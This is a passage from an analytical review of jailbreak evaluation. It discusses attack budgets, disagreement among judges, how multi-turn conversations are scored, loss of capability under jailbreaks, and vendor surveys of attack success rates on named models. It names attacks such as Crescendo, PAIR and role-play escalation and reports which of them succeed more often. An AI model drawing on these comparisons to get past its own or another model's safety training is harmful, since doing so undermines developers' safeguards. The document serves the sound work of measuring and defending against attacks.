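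Averaged over all 20 pairings of attack and target, the smaller budget lowered the success rate by about 15 percentage points and the stricter judging lowered it by about 32. The budget had the larger effect on ActorBreaker and X-Teaming, the judging had the larger effect on CoA and FITD, and neither had much effect on Crescendo.

Crescendo's success rate rose from 74.2% to 79.3% under the smaller budget. Fewer chances should not help an attacker, so this five-point gain, about eight of the 159 behaviours, is probably chance variation between runs. Differences of this size between attacks are therefore weak evidence that one is more effective than another.

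With both controls in place, the ranking changed substantially. Crescendo moved from fourth to first on GPT-4o and also led on both Llama models. On GPT-5, CoA fell from first place at 81.1% to 11.3%, while Crescendo, which had been last at 24.1%, scored 18.3%. X-Teaming was best on GPT-5 at 25.2%, but its lead over Crescendo was 11 behaviours, so the order of those two is less certain than CoA's fall.

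The judge comparison also suggests why the original rankings were misleading. When each judge was used alone, the five-point judge consistently gave the lowest success rates. The two yes-or-no judges usually gave similar rates, except on the FITD attack, where CoA's judge counted less than half as many successes as FITD's own. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a judge designed alongside an attack may be too well fitted to it. Requiring three judges to agree is stricter than relying on any one of them, but it doesn't establish that their verdicts are right.

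The controlled ranking may slightly underrate CoA and FITD, because both also use their judges to determine when the attack has succeeded. A lenient judge can end the search with interactions left, at a weak answer that the other judges then reject. Rerunning all five attacks with the same strict judge guiding the search would show how much of the drop for CoA and FITD comes from stopping too soon.

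In a separate analysis, the team swapped components between attacks while holding the rest fixed. The way an attack writes its messages accounted for most of the variation in success, while the rules for revising and retrying had more moderate effects. This fits Crescendo's good performance under a budget that allowed few retries.

### How success grows with the budget

MT-JailBench compares two budgets. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues reported results for their dialogue search on its 50 goals at several budgets. The table gives the share of goals with at least one reply scored 4 or 5 for harm.

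| Target | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 40% | 74% | 90% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 76% | 96% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With a limit of 10 attempts, gpt-oss-120B would have looked far more resistant than the other three models, but at 100 attempts the gap was only 10 points. Most attacks on the larger model still succeeded, though they took more attempts.

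The simple formula also extrapolates poorly for gpt-oss-120B. If every goal had the same $p$ and the attack succeeded on 40% of them within 10 attempts, the formula would predict 92% at 50 attempts and 99% at 100. The actual figures were 74% and 90%. Differences in difficulty between goals would produce this kind of shortfall. However, the formula is only a rough comparison because earlier scores guided the search, so the attempts were not independent.

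Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues conclude that most gains come early and that large budgets are often inefficient. This holds for the weaker models, but much less for gpt-oss-120B. On that model, 13 goals remained unmet after 50 attempts, and the next 50 attempts succeeded on eight of them. When only the maximum harm score counted as success, the success rate rose from 28% at 10 attempts to 46% at 50 and 72% at 100. The last 50 attempts therefore added more than the 40 before them, and the curve does not show where the rate would have levelled off.

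*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study of newer API models, concludes by contrast that additional rounds of refinement gain the attacker little. Franco ran automated attacks on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using a list of 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. With one attempt per request, TAP succeeded in 8.5% of its attempts on Opus 4.8, 5.0% on Fable 5 and 8.8% on Fable 5.1. Most successful attacks needed only one or two rounds of refinement.

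This conclusion holds for the searches in the study, but longer ones might do better. A quick scorer guided each search and could stop it early, before the five judges evaluated any results. For PAIR on Opus 4.8, the judges confirmed only 15.5% of the successes the scorer flagged, so many searches probably ended on a false success before using their full budget. Early successes would also be expected if some requests were much easier than others, and they reveal little about whether a longer search would succeed on the remaining requests.

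### What a budget implies about real effort

The same numerical budget can cover very different amounts of work. Ten interactions in MT-JailBench may be enough for only one conversation with a few retries, whereas ten attempts in the experiments by Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues are ten complete dialogues, each sent in a single call.

Attacks can also require calls to the attacker's own model, which He and colleagues counted separately. They found no attack driven by a language model that used few calls of both kinds. Some needed few calls to the target only because they did a lot of drafting beforehand. An attacker with a good computer may not mind this, since the provider can't see the drafting.

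He and colleagues chose target calls as their main measure partly because rate limits and account bans can make those calls scarce on a commercial API. Someone running an open-weight model needs only time and computing power to keep trying, so a success rate at 10 interactions is little more than a starting point. The rate at 100 attempts is more relevant, and even that may be too low.

Failure within a small budget is weak evidence that a goal is out of reach. If ten independent tries all fail, the chance of success per try could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a 1% success rate at that confidence level takes 299 trials without a success. Kaur also stresses that such a rate describes the model and the testing procedure together. A more skilled attacker could succeed more often against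 the same model.

Laboratory attackers have an advantage over many real ones because a judge evaluates every reply and signals when to stop. Someone who needs a model's help because they lack expertise may be unable to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, so they might stop too early or keep searching after they have what they wanted.

Real attackers also tend to have one particular goal, whereas an ASR averages over many. In the earlier example, where ten tries gave 45% overall, an attacker would succeed 89% of the time if their goal was in the reachable half and never if it was in the other half.

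## What judges count as success

In MT-JailBench, requiring three judges to agree lowered attack success rates (ASRs) about twice as much as cutting the search budget did. Judges differ so much partly because "success" can mean either that the model complied with a request it should have refused or that the attacker received something useful. A confident but wrong answer to a harmful request is a failure of safety training, but it may not help anyone do harm.

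### From refusal matching to graded rubrics

The simplest judge checks replies against a list of stock refusal phrases. A reply that contains none of them counts as a success, even if it is nonsense or off-topic, while a reply that apologises and then answers in full counts as a failure. These errors can be large. When Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages that models know poorly, they recorded success on 96.0% of goals with refusal matching but 2.7% with a stricter model judge. In a sample of 50 replies from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English.

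Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) made this problem widely known in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They tried to reproduce a published 43% success rate for translated requests on GPT-4 and found that the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They called these replies "empty jailbreaks" because the model doesn't refuse but gives the attacker nothing useful.

Binary model judges are an improvement. A language model or a specially trained classifier reads the request and the reply, then answers yes or no. These judges reject most nonsense, but they can accept harmful text that does not answer the question. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, give the example of a request about physical assault that produced a reply about online abuse. Binary judges also have to count a vague outline as either a success or a failure.

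Graded rubrics avoid the rounding. The StrongREJECT judge decides whether the model refused, then rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, it calculates

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal scores 0, as does a reply with the lowest rating on both scales. A reply rated 3 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores (0.5 + 1)/2, or 0.75. An average score of 0.4 is not the same as an ASR of 40%, since it could come from perfect answers to 40% of requests or mediocre answers to all of them. Researchers who want an ASR have to choose a cut-off, often 0.5.

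Souly and colleagues compared their judge, StrongREJECT, with the median rating of five hired labellers on 1,361 replies. On a 0-to-1 scale, StrongREJECT overstated harm by 0.012 on average, while refusal matching overstated it by 0.484. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, refusal matching's ranking of jailbreak methods had a correlation of −0.39 with the labellers' ranking, so the methods it rated highest tended to be among the less effective ones.

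Liu and colleagues later applied a more demanding standard. They classified replies as refusals, irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect or successful, and gave their judge an "anchored reference", a summary of what a full answer must cover. Five graduate students assessed the same attacks, and a majority vote settled disagreements. The table averages the published results over five attacks on each of four older models.

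| Judge | Average ASR over 20 pairings of attack and model |
|---|---|
| Graduate students | 11.1% |
| Refusal matching | 70.0% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 2.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 35.9% |
| GPT-4 with a harm scale | 38.6% |
| StrongREJECT | 21.1% |
| Liu and colleagues' judge, without the reference | 18.5% |
| Liu and colleagues' judge, with the reference | 9.7% |

The moderation filter's rate is far too low, probably because the filter screens for offensive or dangerous language and a harmful answer can use neutral terms. The reference roughly halved the rate from Liu and colleagues' own judge, bringing it close to the students' figure. Some of that agreement may arise because the team designed both the categories and the judge. StrongREJECT gave almost double the students' rate, although it had shown almost no bias in its own validation. The students probably applied a stricter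 standard for success than the labellers did in 2024.

Even a specific and convincing reply may be wrong. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, collected 154 replies from models that had chosen to give an inaccurate answer instead of refusing. StrongREJECT accepted 95.5% of them as successful jailbreaks, and a plain yes-or-no judge accepted 57.8%. The team's own judge, which looks up each step on the web, accepted 42.2%. Nobody checked that every reply was inaccurate, so some of these acceptances may be correct.

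In a second test, Wu and colleagues put steps from 137 harmless how-to guides in an impossible order. StrongREJECT changed its verdict on only 1.5% of the guides it had previously accepted. The team also re-examined samples of replies that four public benchmarks had labelled successful. On three of the benchmarks, their judge rejected between 22.1% and 51.0% of the sampled replies. They present this as an additional check on usefulness, since a wrong answer can still break a developer's policy.

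Expert review could in principle settle both questions, but few studies use it. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Jailbreak Tax* that judging whether dangerous instructions would work takes considerable expertise. Most "human" labels come from hired labellers or students, who can recognise compliance more easily than a subtle technical error. Souly and colleagues dealt with this by choosing questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. This makes grading easier but excludes the hard-to-find knowledge that would be most useful to an attacker.

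### Agreement between judges and people

Papers that validate their own judge often report high agreement with human annotators. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.84 in three Indian languages. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), judges and people gave final replies the same score on a five-point scale 86.7% of the time, slightly more often than two people did (84.3%). That sample had only 80 examples.

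*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six existing judges on the same test. On 400 replies with human labels, JADES, which breaks a request into parts and scores each part, was right 92.3% of the time, compared with 89.5% for StrongREJECT and 88.3% for the HarmBench classifier. On a second set of 330 replies, which left out refusals, the yes-or-no judge from JailbreakBench was 85.5% accurate, but people rejected about 35% of the replies it had counted as successes. A judge with high accuracy can therefore still badly inflate ASR when true successes are rare.

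*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found judges much less reliable when it compared their verdicts with 6,642 human labels on replies from four open-weight models. On equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, its four judges were on average only slightly more accurate than chance. The HarmBench classifier was right on as few as 45% of one model's replies to plain requests, far below its accuracy in Mu's study.

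Much of the difference comes from how the team selected replies. People labelled only replies that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, so every harmless reply in the set was a false positive for at least one judge. Suppose a test produces 1,000 replies, of which 840 are obvious refusals and 160 are hard cases, half of them harmful. A judge that gets every refusal right and guesses on the hard cases will be 92% accurate overall, but half the successes it reports will be false. The coin-flip result applies to the hard cases, which also determine the ASR.

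The same study found that on some behaviours the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. MT-JailBench's three-judge rule would not catch errors that the judges share.

Judges can also miss real successes. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave the same 900 replies to eight model judges with identical instructions, and their estimates of full compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. Three small models, with 8 or 9 billion parameters, accounted for most of the spread and tended to label harmful answers "evasive" when the answers were written as fiction or history. On a second set of 900 replies, one of these models labeled none of the replies compliant but still agreed with the reference judge on 78.0% of labels, because most replies were clear refusals. Human annotators put compliance at 27.1% and 28.2% on the two sets, well above the reference judge's figures.

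Bin Safi proposes publishing how many replies each judge put in each category, which would immediately reveal a judge that never classifies a reply as a success. Even without the three small models, the highest compliance estimate was 1.7 to 2.8 times the lowest, depending on the set of replies.

### Comparing rates from imperfect judges

Using the same judge throughout does not make a comparison fair if its errors vary between models. Chouldechova and colleagues express the problem in a formula. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, $\text{TPR}$ the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and $\text{FPR}$ the share of failures that it wrongly accepts, the expected result is

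$$\text{expected ASR} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

In their example, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This would happen if the judge accepted 76% of real successes and 16% of failures on the first system, but 90% and 30% on the second. They recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each model and attack. Researchers had already noticed that judges often mistook a particular kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for compliance, although this rarely happened with other models. A judge tested only on open-weight models could therefore give misleading results for an API model.

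Repeated attempts lead to more judging errors, which can also distort the ranking of attacks. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest reported ASR but the lowest after the team corrected for false successes.

The test requests can also undermine a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found that it included questions such as how the subscription model of adult websites works. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activities. A high success rate on such prompts may mean only that the model answered reasonable questions.

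### Scoring a conversation

For multi-turn attacks, researchers must also decide which text the judge should score, because, as Zhang and colleagues note, not every reply in a successful attack has to be harmful. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) shows its judge the whole conversation but scores only the final reply. *SoK* (2026), a review of multi-turn jailbreaks, counts a goal as achieved if any reply within the turn limit scores at least 4 out of 5 for harm. A third option is to judge what all the replies reveal together.

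The cooking assistant from the first section illustrates the difference. Suppose each secret recipe has four essential parts, and a tester holds one conversation about each of ten recipes. An attack succeeds if the scored text contains all four parts.

| Conversations | What the assistant does | Final reply | Worst reply | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Gives all four parts in its last reply | Success | Success | Success |
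| 2 | Gives all four parts, then refuses the last question | Failure | Success | Success |
| 2 | Gives one part in each of four replies | Failure | Failure | Success |
| 1 | Gives three parts in three replies, then refuses | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| 2 | Refuses throughout | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| **ASR** | | **30%** | **50%** | **70%** |

Final-reply scoring misses the two conversations in which the refusal came too late. Worst-reply scoring catches those but misses the recipes that the assistant gave away piece by piece. The conversation that stopped at three parts could be scored either way, since a good cook could probably guess the fourth. If three parts were enough, the whole-conversation ASR would be 80%, and the other two rates would stay the same.

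Scoring the whole conversation most closely measures what an attacker gains, but it is the hardest method to do well. The judge has to separate what the model revealed from what the user already knew, and decide whether harmless pieces add up to something harmful. Scoring only the worst reply is simpler, but longer conversations make the judge more likely to wrongly count an attack as a success, as repeated attempts do.

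Judges have been tested less on multi-turn attacks than on single replies, and the results are not very reassuring. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, two newer judges gave ASRs that differed by about 30% for two open-weight models. *ATTCK-R* (2026) compared three judges with human labels on 279 conversations. Their F1 scores, which penalise both missed and false successes, ranged from 62% to 86%.

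Human raters also misjudge conversations. In *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), raters who listened to multi-turn spoken dialogues recognised about 97% of the unsafe ones but marked roughly 15% of the safe ones as unsafe. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) notes that a "jailbreak" label means an attempt in some datasets and a successful attack in others, so a count of labelled jailbreaks may include failed attempts.

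### Whether jailbroken models lose ability

An empty answer may mean that the model never knew the answer, or that the jailbreak made it perform worse. Souly and colleagues found evidence that jailbreaks can make models perform worse. They tested 37 jailbreak methods on a model without safety training, which would have answered anyway, and on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions. In both tests, the methods that were best at overcoming refusals elsewhere tended to lower the quality of the answers.

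Nikolić and colleagues measured this loss more rigorously by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless questions about mathematics or biology, by instruction or retraining, and then used eight jailbreaks to get answers. They also reworded mathematics problems to sound dangerous, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing safety training would block them. They defined the "jailbreak tax" as

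$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{normal accuracy}}$$

counting only questions that the jailbroken model actually answered. The tax varied enormously between attacks. On school mathematics, PAIR cost Llama 3.1 70B up to 91% of its accuracy. Since the model normally solved 93.9% of these problems, that leaves only about 8%. Some other attacks cost it almost nothing, so the loss was not an inevitable result of overcoming refusal. The largest drop for Claude 3.5 Haiku was 26%. Larger versions of Llama 3.1 did no better than smaller ones.

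PAIR's poor result here is striking because it was among the most effective attacks in Souly and colleagues' comparison. The two studies used different questions and models, which may explain the difference. Another possible reason is that StrongREJECT gives higher scores to convincing answers, and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem can be convincing.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found a much smaller jailbreak tax, or loss of capability, in newer models. The Anthropic team tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, on five Claude models. The models answered multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks of scientific knowledge and reasoning, mostly in biology. For each jailbreak and benchmark, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best score.

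| | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of normal accuracy lost | 33.1% | 7.7% |
| Average loss in percentage points | 20.4 | 7.1 |

More capable models generally lost less accuracy when jailbroken, apparently in part because they were better at understanding the altered questions. Losses were greater on tasks that required reasoning. Across all models, the average loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 12.0% on a biology test that relies mostly on recall. With maximum thinking, Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy under the jailbreak that best evaded Anthropic's filters. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

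That advice is sound, but the two studies don't show that the tax has disappeared for every kind of attack. The largest losses in the earlier study came from attacks such as PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the prompt, and Zhu and colleagues tested only jailbreaks that need no such model. A stronger target model may be better at interpreting a disguised question, but it can't recover information that the rewriting has removed. Choosing the best of ten ways of asking also requires knowing the right answers, which a real attacker usually wouldn't know.

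Neither study tested Crescendo or any other gradually escalating conversation, so those attacks could reduce a model's performance by more or less than the attacks tested. Multiple-choice questions may also understate the loss on longer tasks. In a preliminary test by Zhu and colleagues, a selection of the jailbreaks lowered Opus 4.6's performance on an agentic task by an average of 40%, even though the team used a version of the model without the usual refusals.

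## Surveys that test many models in the same way

Success rates depend so much on the judge and search budget that figures from different papers are hard to compare. Surveys avoid part of this problem by testing many models with the same goals, attacker and judge. The conversations still differ between models, because an adaptive attacker chooses its messages based on each model's replies.

Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security software, has published two such surveys, one of open-weight models and one of API models. Both compare single prompts with attacks over several turns. In the API survey, *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) point out that widely used benchmarks such as HarmBench and AILuminate test only single prompts.

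### Eight open-weight models

*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) tested each of eight open-weight models with 1,024 single prompts and with automated conversations, most of them five to ten turns long. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote the attacker's messages and judged whether each conversation had achieved its goal. The conversations covered 96 harmful goals and used five general strategies, including gradual escalation, role-play and rewording refused requests.

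| Model | Success with single prompts | Success in conversation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70% | 87.02% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | 4.4 |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% | 8.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% | 6.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% | 6.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.33% | 25.86% | 1.7 |

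All eight models were more vulnerable to multi-turn attacks than to single-turn attacks. Cisco describes the increase in attack success rates as two- to tenfold, but the ratios calculated from its published rates range from 1.7 to 8.5.

Chang and colleagues attribute Gemma's low attack success rate in multi-turn conversations to Google's emphasis on safety. The model's small size is another possible explanation. Gemma 3 1B has one billion parameters, far fewer than the other seven models, so it may fail to follow a long conversation or write answers too poor to count as successes. It was not especially resistant to single prompts, where its rate was the fourth highest of the eight.

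The choice of strategy mattered less than the choice of model. For example, the five strategies succeeded between 36.4% and 43.3% of the time against gpt-oss-20b, and between 89.2% and 95.0% of the time against Mistral Large 2. Rewording a refused request was the least effective strategy against Mistral, Llama and Qwen but the most effective against Phi-4, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma. The last three had the lowest or nearly the lowest overall attack success rates, so they probably refused more often, which gave this strategy more chances to work.

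The number of conversations is unclear. Chang and colleagues give a total of 499 "across all models", which would be about 62 per model, but 62 conversations cannot produce a rate of 92.78%. Testing 96 goals with five strategies each would take 480 conversations for a single model, so about 500 per model seems more likely. Even with that many, the 5.8-point difference between Phi-4 and GLM-4.5-Air is within the margin of error, but the much larger gap between Mistral and gpt-oss-20b is not.

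Using GPT-3.5 Turbo as both attacker and judge creates errors that could raise or lower the measured success rates. A stronger attacker would probably succeed more often, but a stricter judge might accept fewer of the replies. Cisco warns of both false positives and false negatives. Hagendorff and colleagues, in *Nature Communications* (2026), used large reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, as attackers. Success rates obtained with an older attacker may therefore be a poor guide to what newer ones can do.

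### Fifteen API models

For the second survey, Conley and Chang tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts (30,090 in total) and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks. Single-prompt success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91%, and multi-turn rates from 7.89% to 88.30%. The table shows the nine models for which they discuss both rates in detail.

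| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
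| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

The other six models, four from Anthropic and two smaller versions of GPT-5.4, had multi-turn rates between 12.18% and 16.20%.

Amazon's three Nova models did much better against multi-turn attacks than against single prompts. The survey didn't test the same requests with and without a conversation, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that conversation weakens a model's safety training. The single prompts were most successful on hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, while the multi-turn tests used a particular automated attacker whose goals included murder, advertising-style branded content and extracting a model's hidden instructions. Many single prompts also contained a complete jailbreak, and Cisco's team selected them partly for their high success rates.

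Different prompts alone could reverse a ranking. Suppose each of two models responds to a given kind of request the same way in both formats, but the single-prompt test has 70% requests for profanity and 30% requests about crime, while the conversation test has 20% and 80%.

| | Success on profanity | Success on crime | Single-prompt test | Conversation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 5% | 43.5% | 16% |
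| Model B | 10% | 30% | 16% | 26% |

Model A looks safer in conversation than on single prompts, and Model B looks less safe, although the format affects neither of them.

Spreading an attack over several messages can also make it less likely to succeed, as in Jordan's experiments with innocent opening questions. More messages give the model more evidence of what the user wants, and an early refusal may make later refusals more likely. Cisco's data are not enough to determine how much of the Nova result comes from such effects and how much from the choice of prompts.

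Conley and Chang conclude that single-turn results do not reliably predict multi-turn results. But most of the disagreement between the two rankings comes from Amazon's models. Without them, the six remaining models in the table have almost the same order in both tests. Gemini 3 Pro swaps places with the reasoning version of Grok, and GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2, though the multi-turn rates of the two GPT models are too close to rank. Similarly, in the open-weight survey, Gemma's move from fourth place to last accounts for much of the change in order.

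Single-prompt results are less useful for predicting how high a model's multi-turn rate will be. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 had single-prompt rates only about half a point apart, but GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate was more than twice as high. A test can't distinguish between models that all score near zero on it, so a harder test may reveal large differences.

The survey's clearest result is for Grok 4.1 Fast. Turning on reasoning lowered its multi-turn rate from 88.30% to 43.47% with the same test system. Its single-prompt rate fell less, from 34.15% to 23.98%. Reasoning may help because the model can consider where a conversation is heading before it replies, as in the defence that Miah and colleagues trained, but Conley and Chang did not examine the model's reasoning or repeat the comparison on other models. They argue that providers should publish the safety effects of such settings, because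 users often cannot see which configuration a product runs.

### Margins of error when attacks share a conversation

Cisco's margins of error assume that every attack is a separate test. For a success rate $p$ measured over $n$ independent attacks, the approximate 95% margin, or half-width, is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The 6,986 multi-turn attacks average about 466 per model. If Claude Opus 4.5 received that many, its measured rate of 11.16% would have a 95% margin of error of 2.9 percentage points, so the true rate would plausibly lie between about 8% and 14%.

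But the attacks came from only 1,456 conversations, or about 97 per model, with an average of 4.8 attacks in each. Attacks within one conversation probably tend to succeed or fail together, since they share a context. If so, 466 attacks contain less information than 466 separate tests. The standard correction is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl(1+(m-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

where $m$ is the average number of attacks per conversation and $\rho$ measures how similar their outcomes are. At $\rho = 0$ the outcomes are independent, and at $\rho = 1$ all attacks in a conversation have the same outcome.

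| Similarity of outcomes, $\rho$ | Half-width for Claude Opus 4.5 | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 points | 8.3% to 14.0% |
| 0.5 | 4.9 points | 6.3% to 16.0% |
| 1 | 6.3 points | 4.9% to 17.4% |

In the last row, the 97 conversations are effectively the sample, and the range includes the measured rates of all seven other models in Cisco's "lower exposure" group (7.89% to 16.20%). The true value of $\rho$ is unknown, but the order within this group should not influence anyone's choice of model.

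Larger differences are more reliable. Even with complete clustering, the 13.5-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 slightly exceeds its margin of error of about 10.6 points. Grok's 44.8-point improvement with reasoning far exceeds its margin of about 12 points.

Conley and Chang recommend a manual review of any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points. This rule flags eight of the 15 models, including GPT-5.2, whose gap is 18.8 points, but not Claude Opus 4.6, whose gap is between 12.6 and 14.0 points. With clustered attacks, the half-width is about 8 points for GPT-5.2 and 7 for Opus 4.6, so the rule could easily have classified either model differently in another run.

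Clustering also affects how often an attacker succeeds at least once in a conversation. The 11.16% rate for Claude Opus 4.5 corresponds to about 52 successes in 466 attacks. If all attacks in a conversation had the same outcome, about 11% of conversations would contain a success. The figure would be around 43% if attacks were independent, and 54% if no conversation contained more than one success. A rate per attack can therefore greatly understate the share of conversations in which the attacker eventually succeeds.

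The open-weight survey avoids this ambiguity by counting success per conversation. However, because the surveys use different units, subtracting Opus 4.5's 11.16% from Mistral's 92.78% does not give the difference in safety between the two models. Cisco also changed the set of single prompts between the surveys, from 1,024 prompts to 2,006.

### Prompts, labels and commercial interests

Both surveys used prompts that Cisco selected. For the API survey, the team combined broad coverage with prompts known to have high success rates, and deliberately included difficult ones on subjects such as violence and self-harm. Conley and Chang warn that the results do not estimate how often such attacks succeed in the real world. The selection could also distort comparisons between models if the chosen prompts had originally succeeded more often against one model family than another.

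The average counts every success equally, regardless of the harm involved. Across all 15 models, attacks succeeded 61.33% of the time for murder-related goals, 48.00% for branded content and 3.70% for bomb threats. Most topics had only five attacks per model, so a model's success rate on a topic was usually a multiple of 20%. Even across all 15 models, the murder figure is based on 75 attacks and has a margin of error of about 11 points, without accounting for clustering.

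Conley and Chang also used success labels that Cisco's testing system had already assigned and did not recheck them. They give no figures for agreement between judges and defer to a separate methodology for the mix of automated and human review. Since judges can be much more accurate on one model than on another, some of the differences between models may come from labelling errors. These errors are more likely to matter for gaps of a few points than for the gap between Grok and Claude.

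Cisco has a commercial interest in the results. It ran the open-weight survey with its own product, and the report recommends professional security tools. In a summary of the API survey, Cisco says that if no model is safe under repeated attack, protection has to move outside the model, and it mentions its product AI Defense. In November, Chang and Varakantam (2026) announced in *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* that Cisco would add an Anthropic model to AI Defense. Anthropic's models had done well in the survey six months earlier, so any future survey by Cisco will compare one of its suppliers with the supplier's competitors.

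These interests are a reason to be careful with Cisco's explanations, though they do not make the rates wrong. Cisco reports that models with wide gaps between single-turn and multi-turn rates tend to come from companies that publicly emphasise capability, and models with narrow gaps from those that emphasise safety. Google's Gemma 3 1B had the narrowest gap in the first survey, which Chang and colleagues credited to Google's approach to safety, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the widest gap in the second.

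### MultiBreak

*MultiBreak*, an independent survey from Simon Fraser University and Microsoft Research, tests models with messages written in advance. Its 10,389 attacks each last two to six turns, and together they cover 2,665 harmful goals. Every model gets the same messages, which makes the comparison fairer than with an adaptive attacker. But the attacker can't react to a refusal or build on an unexpectedly helpful answer, so the results may understate what a real conversation could achieve.

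The team trained language models to write attacks, tested the attacks on several target models, kept those that worked well and used them for further training. Because the team chose attacks for their effectiveness, high success rates are partly a result of how it built the benchmark.

They then tested three small open-weight models and two small API models with two judges, Llama Guard and a small GPT model. They also had people check a sample of the verdicts. The success rates below are for one attempt per attack.

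| Model | Success rate, Llama Guard | Success rate, GPT judge | Llama Guard's agreement with people | GPT judge's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83.3% | 26.6% | 77.2% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.1% | 48.0% | 79.2% | 14.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.8% | 80.4% | 79.2% | 91.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2% | 63.0% | 92.6% | 45.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 67.7% | 69.6% | 77.9% | 88.6% |

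DeepSeek is the most vulnerable model according to Llama Guard and the least vulnerable according to the GPT judge. The GPT judge agreed well with people on the two API models but missed most of the successful attacks on DeepSeek and Qwen, so relying on it alone would have made these open-weight models look much safer than the API models. When each model is scored by the judge that agreed better with people on that model, attack success rates range from 68.2% to 83.3%, with no clear division between open-weight and API models.

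The choice of judge also affected comparisons between benchmarks. With Llama Guard as the judge, MultiBreak's attacks succeeded 74.8% of the time on GPT-4.1-mini, 34.6 percentage points more often than those in MHJ, a set of conversations written by human red-teamers. With the GPT judge, the lead was only 10.3 points. On CoSafe, an older set of three-turn attacks, success rates against GPT-4.1-mini were 1.9% with one judge and 55.2% with the other. A survey that uses only one judge cannot reveal disagreements of this size, however many models it tests.

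The team also tried to measure the effect of adding turns by comparing multi-turn attacks with single prompts that another attack method wrote for the same harmful goals. The multi-turn attacks succeeded more often, and their advantage grew with the number of turns. In five categories where single prompts did especially poorly, six-turn attacks raised the success rate by up to 44.8 percentage points.

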